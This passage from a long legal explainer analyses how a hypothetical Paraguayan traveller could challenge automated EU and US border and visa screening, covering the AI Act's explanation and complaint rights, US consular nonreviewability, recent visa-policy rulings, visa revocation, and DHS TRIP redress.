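| Complaints and explanations (Articles 85 and 86) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for new high-risk systems in Annex III, including migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of EU databases in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

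The later additions to the first row concern sexual images made with AI. The bans also bind the EU databases, with no grace period.

ETIAS may miss the concession meant for it because it still has no launch date. If it opened in 2028 and its screening counted as AI, it would arguably have to comply from the first day. If it opened in autumn 2027, it would probably fall under the August 2030 deadline instead. The agencies could reply that the contractor placed the software on the market on delivery, long before any traveller used it.

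The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had commented on the proposal in January 2026. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective, but were concerned about its effect on fundamental rights. A later start date would also mean that more systems counted as old and largely escaped the Act, an exemption they had opposed in 2021. They asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

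The authorities had mixed success. They doubted that the Commission's proposed start date, which depended on when standards were ready, would give enough legal certainty, and the final law has fixed dates instead. But it delays the transparency duties along with the rest, so authorities using high-risk systems need not tell applicants about them until December 2027 at the earliest.

The authorities also defended the rule that providers must register a system listed in Annex III even if they have declared it not high-risk. The Commission had proposed to abolish this duty, which would have saved at most 1,485 companies 100 euros each. EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned in their press release that abolishing it would give companies an incentive to claim exemptions and avoid public scrutiny. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the entry. This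 changes little for migration systems, because their entries are not public.

New Article 4a might help applicants. It lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, a standard the data protection authorities had asked the legislators to restore. Frontex would need data that the ETIAS form does not collect to find out whether a rule about one nationality and city mostly flags members of an ethnic minority. Article 4a could allow it to test the rule with such data, but only if the rule is part of an AI system.

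### Complaining from Asunción

Article 85 lets any natural or legal person with grounds to believe the Act has been infringed complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the person affected, so Benítez, her cousin in Madrid or an association could all complain. For migration systems, the authority must be the data protection regulator or a body with equivalent independence.

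In December 2026 she would have few grounds for complaint under the Act, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The most relevant rule in force is the ban on AI that predicts, solely from a profile, whether someone will commit a crime. A security screening rule might come close to falling under this ban, but Spain would reply that an officer assesses each case, which would lead to the same dispute over the word "solely" as under the GDPR. A rule about overstaying is further from the ban, because overstaying is not a crime in every country.

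Once the duties apply, a complaint could prompt the regulator to demand documents, order corrections or take a system out of use, but the regulator only has to take complaints into account in its supervision, under its own procedures. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not give complainants a right to sue if they hear nothing for three months.

Equality bodies and similar institutions can obtain documents that the Act requires, such as impact assessments, which they could use to investigate discrimination. Since the Omnibus, they have to request these documents through the market surveillance authority rather than directly from the provider or deployer. The data protection authorities feared that this extra step would be inefficient. The final text requires the market surveillance authority to act without undue delay, and equality bodies and similar institutions keep any power they have under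 other laws to request documents directly.

### Who may demand an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

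Suppose that ETIAS is running in 2031, every deadline has passed and a court has accepted that the screening rule is AI. Benítez, who is in Asunción, asks the Spanish national unit for an explanation. The unit could refuse by citing Article 2(1)(g), which extends the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union".

A person assessed from abroad would have two good arguments that she is entitled to an explanation under Article 86. First, Article 86 places its duty on the deployer, and Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU wherever the people they assess live. Second, Annex III expressly covers people who intend to enter a member state, most of whom are still abroad when an authority assesses them, and it would be strange to class a system as high-risk because of the danger to them and then deny them an explanation.

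The unit could answer that Article 2(1)(g) would be pointless if people everywhere were covered, and that legislators may have wanted authorities to test their systems for outsiders' benefit without giving each outsider a claim. The unit probably has the stronger case on the wording alone, although the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. If the unit is right, a Paraguayan student in Madrid whose residence permit Spain refused to renew could demand an explanation, but Benítez could not. The GDPR does not have this gap, because its application depends on where the authority is established.

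The restriction matters less for Article 85, which doesn't require the complainant to be an affected person. The harder problem there is learning that an AI system was used, since she can't access the register.

Another obstacle is timing. The Omnibus delayed Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, but not Article 86. An authority could argue that until December 2027 there is no high-risk system to explain. Applicants already in the EU could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the legislators chose not to postpone it. The authority has a stronger argument for older systems, because Article 111 generally keeps them outside the Act until their design changes significantly or the 2030 deadline arrives.

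### What an explanation could add to an appeal

If Benítez did obtain an explanation, she might learn from it that a screening rule flagged her, that the officer saw no adverse record and that he asked for no further documents. She would then know to challenge both the rule and the officer's assessment, and a judge could compare the explanation with the logs. She would not necessarily learn the rule's error rate or how it treats other groups.

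The right to an explanation under Article 86 would be most useful when an officer genuinely took part in the decision. The GDPR's duty to explain a decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 could therefore require an account of what the software contributed. However, EU or national law may restrict the right, and a government would probably invoke security. The Act also sets no deadline for the answer. As the time limit for an appeal may be only a month, the person affected should appeal first and ask the court to obtain the explanation.

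Neither an explanation nor a complaint can overturn the refusal. An authority that fully explains a bad decision has met its duty under Article 86, and the decision stands. A complaint under Article 85 concerns the system, so even if the regulator has the rule withdrawn, the Act does not reopen earlier refusals. Benítez would still have to win her ETIAS appeal in Spain or apply again. A new application would not match the withdrawn rule, but her earlier refusal would produce a hit, and an officer would have to decide how much weight to give that refusal.

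## US visa refusals and the courts

If Benítez wanted to visit a friend in Miami, she would need a tourist visa from the US embassy in Asunción, because Paraguayans cannot travel to the United States on an online authorisation. A consular officer would interview her, probably for a few minutes, and decide. If he refused, she would have no equivalent of the Schengen appeal. American courts generally do not review a consular officer's decision on a visa, a rule called consular nonreviewability. But they review some of the general instructions that officers follow, and in 2025 and 2026 visa applicants and organisations won several rulings against such instructions.

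### What the consulate tells a refused applicant

When an officer finds an applicant inadmissible, the Immigration and Nationality Act, the main US immigration statute, requires a written notice that states the finding and lists the legal provision behind it. The officer need not give the facts. The duty does not apply to refusals on criminal or security grounds, so applicants facing the most serious allegations may receive no notice. The Secretary of State may waive the duty for anyone else.

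Most refused tourists receive a letter citing section 214(b) of the Act, which presumes that every applicant intends to immigrate until she convinces the officer otherwise. Benítez could not learn from such a letter, just as she could not from box 13 on the Schengen form, whether a program had flagged her.

Some notices also rule out any further step. In an email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an officer named the presidential proclamation that barred the applicant and added, "Today's decision cannot be appealed." Applicants for immigrant visas, which lead to permanent residence, have a year to send more evidence and ask for reconsideration, while a tourist can only apply and pay again. The Act also makes visa records confidential. A judge who needs them may ask for copies, but the Secretary decides whether to supply them.

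### Whose rights count

Courts base the doctrine on Congress's power to decide which foreigners may enter, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained in *Chen v. Rubio* (2025). They add that visa decisions can affect foreign relations, which judges are badly placed to assess. In *Al-Shakliah v. Rubio* (May 2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the doctrine protects a decision even if the officer ignored the regulations or made an error of fact or law. If software confused Benítez with a stranger on a watchlist, that mistake alone would not be enough for a court to review her refusal.

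US courts generally do not review visa refusals, with two exceptions. Congress can authorise review by statute, and a court may examine a refusal that burdens the constitutional rights of a US citizen. Applicants abroad cannot use the second exception on their own behalf, because they have no constitutional right to enter the country.

The second exception goes back to *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak. The law barred advocates of communism unless the attorney general granted a waiver, and he declined, saying that Mandel had departed from his stated plans on an earlier visit. The academics sued, claiming a First Amendment right to hear him. The Supreme Court accepted that the refusal affected their rights but held that judges may not look behind a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason", meaning one lawful on its face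 and sincerely given.

A very short reason can meet this test. In *Kerry v. Din* (2015), an American challenged the refusal of a visa to her Afghan husband. Justice Kennedy, whose opinion lower courts have followed, thought the government had given a sufficient reason by citing the statute's terrorism provision. The government did not have to say what the husband had done, unless his wife could make a plausible case that the officer had acted in bad faith.

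In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court applied similar deference to a general rule, a proclamation that restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The Court accepted that Americans separated from their relatives had standing. It assumed it could look beyond the proclamation's text, but asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to national security, and upheld the proclamation by five votes to four.

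*Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) narrowed the exception for citizens. Sandra Muñoz, an American lawyer, had married a Salvadoran, Luis Asencio-Cordero. The consulate in San Salvador refused him a visa, citing a provision about people who intend to commit unlawful acts. The couple suspected that the officer had taken his tattoos for gang symbols, and they submitted an expert's opinion that the tattoos had no gang meaning. The government disclosed only after they sued that the officer believed Asencio-Cordero belonged to the gang MS-13. The majority held that a citizen has no constitutional right to have her foreign spouse admitted, so Muñoz had no right that would allow a court to review the refusal.

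A free speech claim can still get a visa refusal reviewed in court, but marriage alone cannot. A university that had invited Benítez to lecture would have a better case than an American husband. In *Chen v. Rubio*, US citizens sued after the consulate in Guangzhou refused visas to their family members, and they lost, as Muñoz had. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims, one because it was filed in the wrong court and the others under the doctrine.

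### The 75-country visa ban

In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, saying they might come to rely on public benefits. *Federal Court Vacates State Department's 75-Country Immigrant Visa Suspension* (Mehta and Chowdhary, 2026) describes a cable (a written instruction to embassies) that required officers to interview applicants as usual and assess whether each was likely to depend on benefits. Officers had to refuse even applicants who passed this assessment, under a section of immigration law meant for people who have not shown that they qualify. The department said it needed time to develop new screening procedures.

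The Catholic Legal Immigration Network (CLINIC) sued in New York with other plaintiffs, including would-be immigrants, the American relatives sponsoring them, and organisations that help immigrants (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Catholic Legal Immigration Network, Inc. v. Rubio*). On 21 August 2026 Judge Jeannette Vargas ruled for them on the main points. She called the policy "patently unlawful" (Singh and Raymond, 2026).

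Vargas held that the individual plaintiffs had standing because the policy had deprived them or their relatives of a meaningful opportunity to obtain a visa. That loss was itself the injury, so they did not have to prove that they or their relatives would otherwise have received a visa. The association African Communities Together had standing through one of its members. Vargas did not decide whether CLINIC also had standing, since other plaintiffs did.

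None of these plaintiffs needed a constitutional right to enter. They relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to set it aside. Consular nonreviewability did not bar the case because they challenged a department-wide rule rather than one officer's judgment. The APA generally allows review only of "final agency action", a completed decision with legal consequences. The law-firm blog EB-5 Insights reports that Vargas found the directive was binding policy rather than guidance.

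On the merits, the policy failed for three main reasons:

- The Act has forbidden discrimination by nationality in issuing immigrant visas since 1965. *Trump v. Hawaii* did not help the government, because that case concerned entry to the country, which this ban does not cover.
- Officers may refuse a visa only on a ground laid down in law, and the cable made them refuse people after they had found no such ground.
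- Congress gave the power to grant or refuse visas to consular officers and expressly kept it from the Secretary of State, who had taken it over by dictating the result.

The plaintiffs lost two arguments. They argued that the policy replaced individual assessment of who might need benefits, but Vargas pointed out that officers still made that assessment before the cable overrode it. They also argued that the department should have published a draft of the policy and invited comments. That requirement covers rules that create legal rights or obligations for the public, and Vargas found that the cable imposed duties only on officers. Six other claims remained undecided.

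Vargas cancelled the policy for everyone, including people who had not sued, and cancelled every refusal based solely on it. Officers had to reconsider those applications but could still refuse them on other grounds. The conservative website Legal Insurrection noted in *Biden Judge Blows Up Trump's 75-Country Visa Freeze* (2026) that the ruling itself did not give anyone a visa. A separate proclamation restricting entry from 39 countries stayed in force.

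### After the ruling

Within days, the plaintiffs asked Vargas to enforce her judgment. The Legal Aid Society's *Amid Reports of Mass Visa 'Pause,' Groups File Emergency Motion* (2026) describes reports that the State Department had suspended immigrant visa appointments worldwide, citing a training programme. The groups, which announced their motion on 26 August, called the training a pretext.

The department later said it had begun reprocessing the applications, about 43,000 in all, according to Law360's *State Dept. Starts Reprocessing 43K Paused Visa Applications*. An official warned that this estimate, based on notes in the files, could be too high or too low. EconoTimes' *U.S. Appeals Court Keeps 75-Country Visa Pause Vacated* (2026) reports that by 30 September officers had decided about 706 of the refused applications, approving about 318 and refusing about 388. Deciding the whole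 group at that pace would take nearly seven years, although the first weeks may be a poor guide. The 388 new refusals are on ordinary grounds, and the courts will not normally review them.

On 19 October the Second Circuit left the cancellation of the policy in place but temporarily suspended Vargas's order on the individual refusals. It referred the government's request for a longer suspension to a three-judge panel, which had not set a date for its decision by 26 October. The government said it was continuing its reviews anyway, and asked Vargas to wait for the panel before ruling on enforcement.

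Immigrants' lawyers accuse the department of deliberate delay, which it denies. The family of Dustin Hoffman, a US Army veteran, was still waiting in late October. He was in Argentina with his Colombian wife and their two children after the department asked for more financial evidence. The title of Martínez-Beltrán (2026), *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad*, describes their position. Like the Syrian family in *M.N.*, they had no visa despite a judgment in their favour, or at least against the policy that had stopped them.

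### Policies and individual refusals

Courts in Washington, DC, have distinguished between policies and refusals in more detail. The 102 plaintiffs in *Thein v. Trump*, from Afghanistan, Burma, Togo, Somalia and Iran, had won the diversity visa lottery, which gives people from countries with little migration to the United States a chance to immigrate. A June 2025 proclamation had suspended entry from their countries, and the State Department had told officers to refuse visas as well. The winners would lose their chance for good if they did not have visas by midnight on 30 September.

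In *Thein v. Trump* (2025), Judge Sooknanan divided the visa applicants by the status of their applications. Officers had definitively refused two of them, and she held that she probably could not review those refusals, even though she thought the instruction behind them was probably unlawful. Another 82 were in "administrative processing", which meant that officers had marked their applications as refused but were still working on them. The State Department promised these applicants another decision on its website.

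Sooknanan compared the applicants to a driver who asks for a parking permit. The clerk says he must first check whether any are left, then never calls her back. He has decided something, but not whether she gets a permit. The doctrine did not apply because the applicants were complaining that nobody had decided their cases. Sooknanan ordered the department to try in good faith to decide those cases by the deadline, without relying on the proclamation.

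Another judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, disagreed in 2026. *Nikkho v. Rubio* concerned an American's wife whose visa application had been in administrative processing since an interview in May 2025. The judge held that the officer had already refused her and had no remaining duty to act. Until a higher court settles the question, whether an applicant delayed by a computer check can get judicial review may depend on which judge hears her case.

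*Al-Shakliah* involved the same proclamation. In June 2025 the US embassy in Djibouti told Nasser Al-Shakliah, a Yemeni research chemist, that his family's visas were ready to collect. The proclamation took effect the next day, and the embassy cancelled the visas. A Sudanese doctor with a hospital post in Michigan had resigned from his previous job, bought tickets and rented a home when officers cancelled his visa.

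Both families asked the court to undo the refusals and to declare the underlying policies unlawful. Boasberg dismissed the first request but let most of the second proceed. He was not persuaded that the officers' lack of real choice mattered, because he thought the doctrine depends on what the plaintiff challenges. Applicants may challenge a policy even after being refused visas under it, provided they seek to change how officers apply it in future.

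This is stricter than *CLINIC*, where Vargas cancelled the refusals that followed solely from the unlawful policy. Boasberg would leave such refusals standing and let the applicants challenge only the policy. The Second Circuit has suspended Vargas's cancellation of the refusals for now. If the panel sides with the government, the 43,000 would depend on the department's willingness to reopen their files.

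In July 2026 Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case brought by an organisation that had no visa application. The case concerned a policy against foreigners whom the State Department accused of censoring Americans. The department had used the policy to deny visas and to seek the removal of people already in the country, including the head of one of the coalition's member organisations. The coalition has about 500 members in 47 countries, many of whom study disinformation.

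The government argued that there was only a narrow visa policy, followed by separate individual decisions. Boasberg found a single policy, largely because officials had described their later actions as applying the earlier policy. He relied partly on a cable telling officers to search applicants' work histories and LinkedIn profiles for jobs in fact-checking or content moderation. The government had never released the cable, but it acknowledged that the cable existed, and journalists had reported its contents.

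The coalition had standing because the policy had damaged its own work. Members withheld their names from its research report, and it had to split its annual meeting between two countries at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. Boasberg distinguished these harms from money spent opposing a policy, which does not give an organisation standing. The government cited provisions that restrict lawsuits over removals and visa revocations, but he held that these did not bar an outside organisation's challenge to a general policy. He suspended the policy because it probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating against a viewpoint.

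### Is a screening algorithm a policy?

These cases were about written instructions, so applying them to an automated program is an inference. Suppose a State Department cable required officers in every country to run tourist visa applicants through a program that rates their risk from age, occupation and home city. The program rates Benítez high-risk, and an officer refuses her a visa under section 214(b). She could not ask a court to decide whether the rating was right or whether the officer should have ignored it, but she could try to challenge the cable and the program.

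There is a fairly strong argument that the hypothetical cable and program are a policy. In *Al-Shakliah*, Boasberg allowed challenges to written directives that applied to all affected applicants and existed independently of any one case. The cable has both features, and the program would apply the same criteria more uniformly than officers do. The government might reply that every rating is an individual assessment, but officers in *CLINIC* also assessed each applicant individually, and Vargas still found a general policy. If one officer used a tool on his own initiative, however, there might be no department-wide decision to challenge.

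The first practical obstacle would be proof, because the refusal letter need not mention software and visa records are confidential. Plaintiffs in the recent cases could point to a cable. In *Al-Shakliah*, citing one was enough for the case to proceed, although the government complained that the court would have to go on a "treasure hunt" for the facts. Benítez might have only a suspicion and a sudden rise in refusals of young Paraguayans, which a new ambassador or an economic crisis could also explain. Without a leak, a public register or a government document such as a contract, her case could end before the government had to hand over its files.

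A footnote in *Thein* illustrates how little a judge may learn even about a system whose existence is public. A 1994 law requires officers who issue visas to certify that they have checked the Automated Visa Lookout System, or a similar list, and found no basis for exclusion. The government cited this law at the hearing to support its power to refuse. Sooknanan declined to rely on it, partly because nothing before her showed what information the system contained. The missing evidence hurt the government in that case, but an applicant who claimed that the system was inaccurate would have to supply such evidence herself.

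The next obstacle is final agency action, and here the details of the cable matter:

| What the cable requires | Is it likely to be final agency action? |
|---|---|
| Refuse everyone above a certain score | Yes; this is close to the mandatory refusals in *CLINIC* |
| Obtain a supervisor's approval before issuing a visa to anyone above it | Arguable; the officer can still say yes, but the flagged applicant faces an extra hurdle |
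| Read the score and give it whatever weight seems right | Doubtful; the government would call it advice without legal consequences |

In the third case, Benítez's lawyer could argue that officers almost always follow the score, much as German banks followed SCHUFA's. Proving this would require refusal figures that only the department has. The argument may also be weaker in the United States, because the SCHUFA judgment interpreted a law specifically about automated decisions, and the APA has no rule on them.

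Benítez would also need to show that the program breaks a law. The ban on nationality discrimination protects applicants for immigrant visas but not tourists. Even for immigrants, the Act leaves the Secretary free to determine procedures for processing applications, and the government would surely describe a sorting tool as a procedure. That argument would have less success if the tool made people of one nationality fail. The third ground in *CLINIC* may be more useful to her. The Secretary cannot take decisions that belong to consular officers, and a program written in Washington that dictates refusals arguably takes those decisions. This ground does not help if the program only advises the officers.

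Her remaining argument would be that the program is arbitrary, for example because nobody tested whether its ratings predict overstays. American courts can set aside agency action that lacks a reasoned basis. However, the APA excludes matters that a statute leaves so completely to an agency's discretion that a court has no standard to apply. Section 214(b) requires little more than that the applicant satisfy the officer, and the government would argue that this leaves it free to choose how to screen people. In *Al-Shakliah* it made a similar argument about exceptions to the travel ban. It lost at that stage because the proclamation promised individual consideration and the families alleged that the State Department had made that consideration a sham. A promise in the department's manual to assess each applicant individually could give Benítez a similar but weaker standard, since an agency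 can rewrite its manual.

An organisation might be better placed to sue than Benítez, who would have to show that she intended to apply again and would face the same program. After *Coalition for Independent Technology Research*, a group that helps visa applicants could try to show that the program had disrupted its services. It could not rely on the cost of campaigning against the program, and it would still need to prove that officers used the program. Campaigners had a similar difficulty with a British visa-sorting tool, whose workings the government kept secret.

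If the court cancelled the program, applicants who had never heard of it would benefit. But under Boasberg's view, Benítez's own visa refusal would probably stand, so she would have to pay for a new application and disclose the refusal on the form.

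## US traveller screening and visa revocation

If an officer in Asunción gave Benítez a tourist visa, US agencies would continue their checks, as they do for other visa holders, and the State Department could cancel the visa at any time. Other software checks travellers who need no visa. Congress has barred most of the people these systems turn away from going to court, so they depend on administrative complaints.

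### ESTA and the Automated Targeting System

Citizens of about 40 countries, most of them in Europe, can visit the United States without a visa if they get authorisation through the Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA), an older American counterpart of ETIAS. They fill in an online form about their passport, job, criminal record and past travel, and pay about 40 dollars. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, decides each application. An authorisation normally lasts two years.

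CBP uses its Automated Targeting System to screen these applicants, along with airline passengers and many others. According to the department's privacy assessments, the system compares travellers with watchlists, warrants and earlier border records. It also applies risk profiles, which are rules that analysts have derived from past investigations and intelligence. The department says the system does not give travellers a numerical score. Officers review the hits and may question someone on arrival or refuse the authorisation.

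A refused ESTA applicant learns little more than the result, and the ESTA statute bars courts from reviewing eligibility decisions. The applicant could apply for a visa instead, but CBP warns that consulates cannot explain an ESTA refusal or fix its cause. If the consulate also refused, the doctrine of consular nonreviewability would normally shield that decision from court review too.

Brouwer and colleagues based their example of the baffled consular officer on a cancelled authorisation that the architect Eyal Weizman described in the London Review of Books in February 2020. In the example, the officer also wants the names and contact details of everyone in the traveller's network, so the traveller can have a quick human review only by handing over data about people who have not applied for anything.

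### Social media and continuous vetting

Since 2019 the State Department has required nearly all visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. The ESTA form has included a similar optional question since 2016, and in December 2025 CBP proposed to make it compulsory. A directive of 25 March 2025 required consular officers to search the accounts of all student visa applicants for terrorism-related grounds for refusal, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

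A social media post is harder to check than a passport number. If Benítez joked online in the mixture of Spanish and Guaraní that many Paraguayans speak, a translation program might translate the joke as a threat. She would have to know which post caused the trouble before she could explain the joke.

In August 2025 the State Department said that all of the more than 55 million people with valid US visas were subject to continuous vetting, including for overstays, crimes and support for terrorism. Much of this vetting is data matching, since a new arrest or a late departure creates a record. If the checks wrongly flagged one visa holder in a thousand, that would be more than 55,000 people.

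Governments can also use data matching to apply a new policy to many people. In August 2026 the Associated Press, quoted in Masnick's *Visa revocation*, reported a plan to revoke up to 200,000 business and tourist visas whose holders had sought asylum. A State Department spokesman confirmed that the department was working with Homeland Security to identify these people. In principle, this requires only comparing a list of visas with a list of asylum claims. Someone correctly listed on both has no error to report and would have to challenge the policy itself.

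### What the government discloses about AI

Federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. Homeland Security's inventory has included commercial software that CBP uses to search social media. Such entries describe a tool's purpose in a few sentences, which may be enough to prompt a question, but they rarely show how often the tool is wrong. The inventories also leave out national security systems, so a visa tool that is missing from them may still be in use.

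The best-known claim about AI and visas is a March 2025 Axios report that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The programme would reportedly include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts to find apparent supporters of Hamas. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the launch to 6 March. It also records that in April the software company Palantir received $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a surveillance platform for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Neither the Axios report nor the ImmigrationOS record shows that software chose a particular visa for revocation.

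Officials have described simpler methods. After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the deputy secretary of state invited the public to send him foreigners' comments about it. The State Department then announced on X that it had revoked six visas, including that of a Paraguayan who had insulted Kirk. Later that week it posted that it had heard the social network Bluesky was a good place to research visa revocations. Officials could have found any of these visa holders through an algorithm, a tip from the public or their own browsing.

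Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that his department was automating immigration processing and would start its first AI platform within 30 days, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026). The first task would be the backlog in DACA, a programme for people who came to the United States as children. Mullin also wanted a mobile app and a system that would not accept an application until it was filled in correctly.

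These plans would affect Benítez only indirectly, because the State Department issues visas abroad, while Homeland Security mostly handles applications and petitions filed in the United States. A form that catches mistakes would save many people from needless refusals. But someone whose situation does not fit the form might be unable to submit it, and would then have no refusal to appeal. Mullin also said that the department was re-vetting many people whom the previous administration had approved.

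### Revocation under section 221(i)

Section 221(i) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets a consular officer or the Secretary of State revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion". John Armstrong, a senior consular official, testified that this allows revocation for any reason. Officers should notify the holder if practicable but need not hold a hearing first. The State Department may revoke a visa on suspicion, without finding the person ineligible.

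Congress also barred courts from reviewing these revocations, except in deportation proceedings where the revocation is the only ground for deporting the person. Benítez could eventually contest a revocation before a judge if officers revoked her visa after she landed in the United States and then tried to deport her on that ground alone. If they revoked it while she was still in Asunción, there would be no deportation proceedings, and she could only apply for another visa.

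Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the power to revoke visas as an extension of the power to refuse them. He argues that if the government learns something that would have led it to refuse a visa, it should be able to revoke the visa. This is consistent, since a person abroad has no right to the visa in either case. But it depends on the new information being true, and it leaves out what the holder has done in the meantime. She may have paid tuition or given up a job because of the visa, which a first-time applicant is less likely to have done.

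In August 2026, Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026) that section 221(i) and a related deportation power violate the First and Fifth Amendments when the government uses them against protected speech. The plaintiffs were Stanford's student newspaper, whose foreign writers had withdrawn articles and refused assignments, and an anonymous foreign student. Wise declined to issue an injunction for now, and the government was expected to appeal, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration*.

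The ruling helps people who are lawfully in the United States. Benítez would struggle to rely on it from Paraguay, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A group in the United States might sue over a revocation policy in its own name, as the disinformation researchers did in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research*.

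### *AAUP v. Rubio* and the list of 5,000 names

The fullest evidence of how officials chose people for revocation comes from a case about campus protests. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its campus chapters and the Middle East Studies Association sued in Massachusetts in March 2025. They argued that the government was arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian activism, and that this kept American colleagues from hearing those people's views. After hearing 15 witnesses over nine days, Judge William Young found in September 2025 that officials had targeted protected speech to silence it. Wise's later decision sets out his findings, which both sides in her case accepted.

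Analysts at Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, checked more than 5,000 names of people involved in protests. At least three quarters of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on roughly 100 to 200 people and sent between 10 and 50 cases to the State Department. In this account, people selected the cases, but the website determined whose files they opened, as a screening rule does in ETIAS.

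The analysts discarded at least 95 percent of the names, so they did not simply accept the list. But Young found that officials almost always approved the names the analysts sent them, and he called the process "essentially frictionless". He saw almost no evidence that anyone had seriously asked whether political speech could count as support for terrorism. The parties in California agreed that 25 to 30 percent of referrals about visa holders do not lead to revocation or deportation. That is hard to reconcile with Young's finding, unless the figure also covers referrals unconnected with the protests.

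The file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, is an example of a report with little evidence. It recorded no criminal history and attached a newspaper article she had co-written and a Canary Mission post about her. It also included a news story about a student group suspended over signs showing weapons, although the analysts had not found pictures of those signs. Rubio told Congress that he had "proudly" revoked her visa. The government denied having any policy of punishing protected speech, but Armstrong testified that, in his opinion, even a call to limit military aid to Israel could have immigration consequences.

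A right to an explanation of an AI system would not have shown someone in Öztürk's position the source of the problem, which was an anonymous website. She needed to know where her name had come from and what the officials had read about her.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge any change in their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part of the ruling, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The institute, which represents the plaintiffs, lists the appeal as fully briefed and awaiting an argument date.

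One issue on appeal is who should be protected. According to the ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio*, limiting protection to members would force the associations to give the government their membership lists, the last thing frightened foreign members would want. The ACLU of Maine and its allies therefore asked the appeals court to block the policy for everyone.

### *UAW v. State Department* and the claim of AI monitoring

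In a second case, which centres on AI, the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued in New York in October 2025. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the unions' other lawyers, the unions allege that the government uses automated technologies and AI to monitor the online speech of foreigners lawfully in the country. They also object to a requirement that some visa holders who reapply make their profiles public.

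The unions say the programme has weakened them. According to EFF, members reported posting less criticism of the administration, staying away from rallies and avoiding public association with their union, and one did not report a wage claim. The members' fear does not depend on how the monitoring works, so the unions could show harm without first proving what the software does.

In its May 2026 reply, the U.S. government (2026) argued that the unions lacked standing and that three provisions of immigration law barred the suit. On 1 October Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected both arguments and let the case proceed. He gave the government until 16 October to answer the complaint and scheduled a conference for 21 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's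 Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026) calls the decision the unions' first major ruling. It settled only whether the court could hear the case, so the use of AI remains an allegation.

The case could still produce information useful to people abroad. If it continues, the government may have to disclose records about the software, or at least admit or deny specific claims about it. But Hellerstein could keep the records confidential, so that only the lawyers would see them.

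### Complaining to DHS TRIP

A traveller abroad who cannot sue can use the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which Homeland Security opened in 2007. It is free, and nationality does not matter. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The traveller fills in an online form, describes what happened and uploads a copy of her passport.
2. She receives a redress control number, which she can use to follow the inquiry and add to later flight bookings.
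3. Staff compare her details with government records and send the file to the agency concerned, such as CBP, the State Department or the FBI-run centre that maintains the terrorist watchlist.
4. The agency corrects any mistake it finds, and the programme sends her a closing letter.

The programme works best for mistaken identity. If the cousin in Madrid shared a name and birth date with a suspect, staff could add a note that stops the computer from confusing the two, and the redress number would help airlines tell them apart. Homeland Security has said that about 98 percent of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them could travel afterwards.

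The closing letter usually does not confirm or deny that the person is on a watchlist. Since 2015 the government has told US citizens and permanent residents who could not board a flight whether they are on the No Fly List, and sometimes why. It does not give other foreigners this information. CBP also warns refused ESTA applicants that an inquiry may not resolve their ineligibility. If Benítez lost her visa because of a post or a risk profile, staff might find all her records accurate and close the case.

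The case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, shows how hard it can be to undo even a plain error. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She was able to fly home, but the State Department then revoked her visa. She applied to the redress scheme that preceded DHS TRIP, but the reply did not tell her whether she was on a list.

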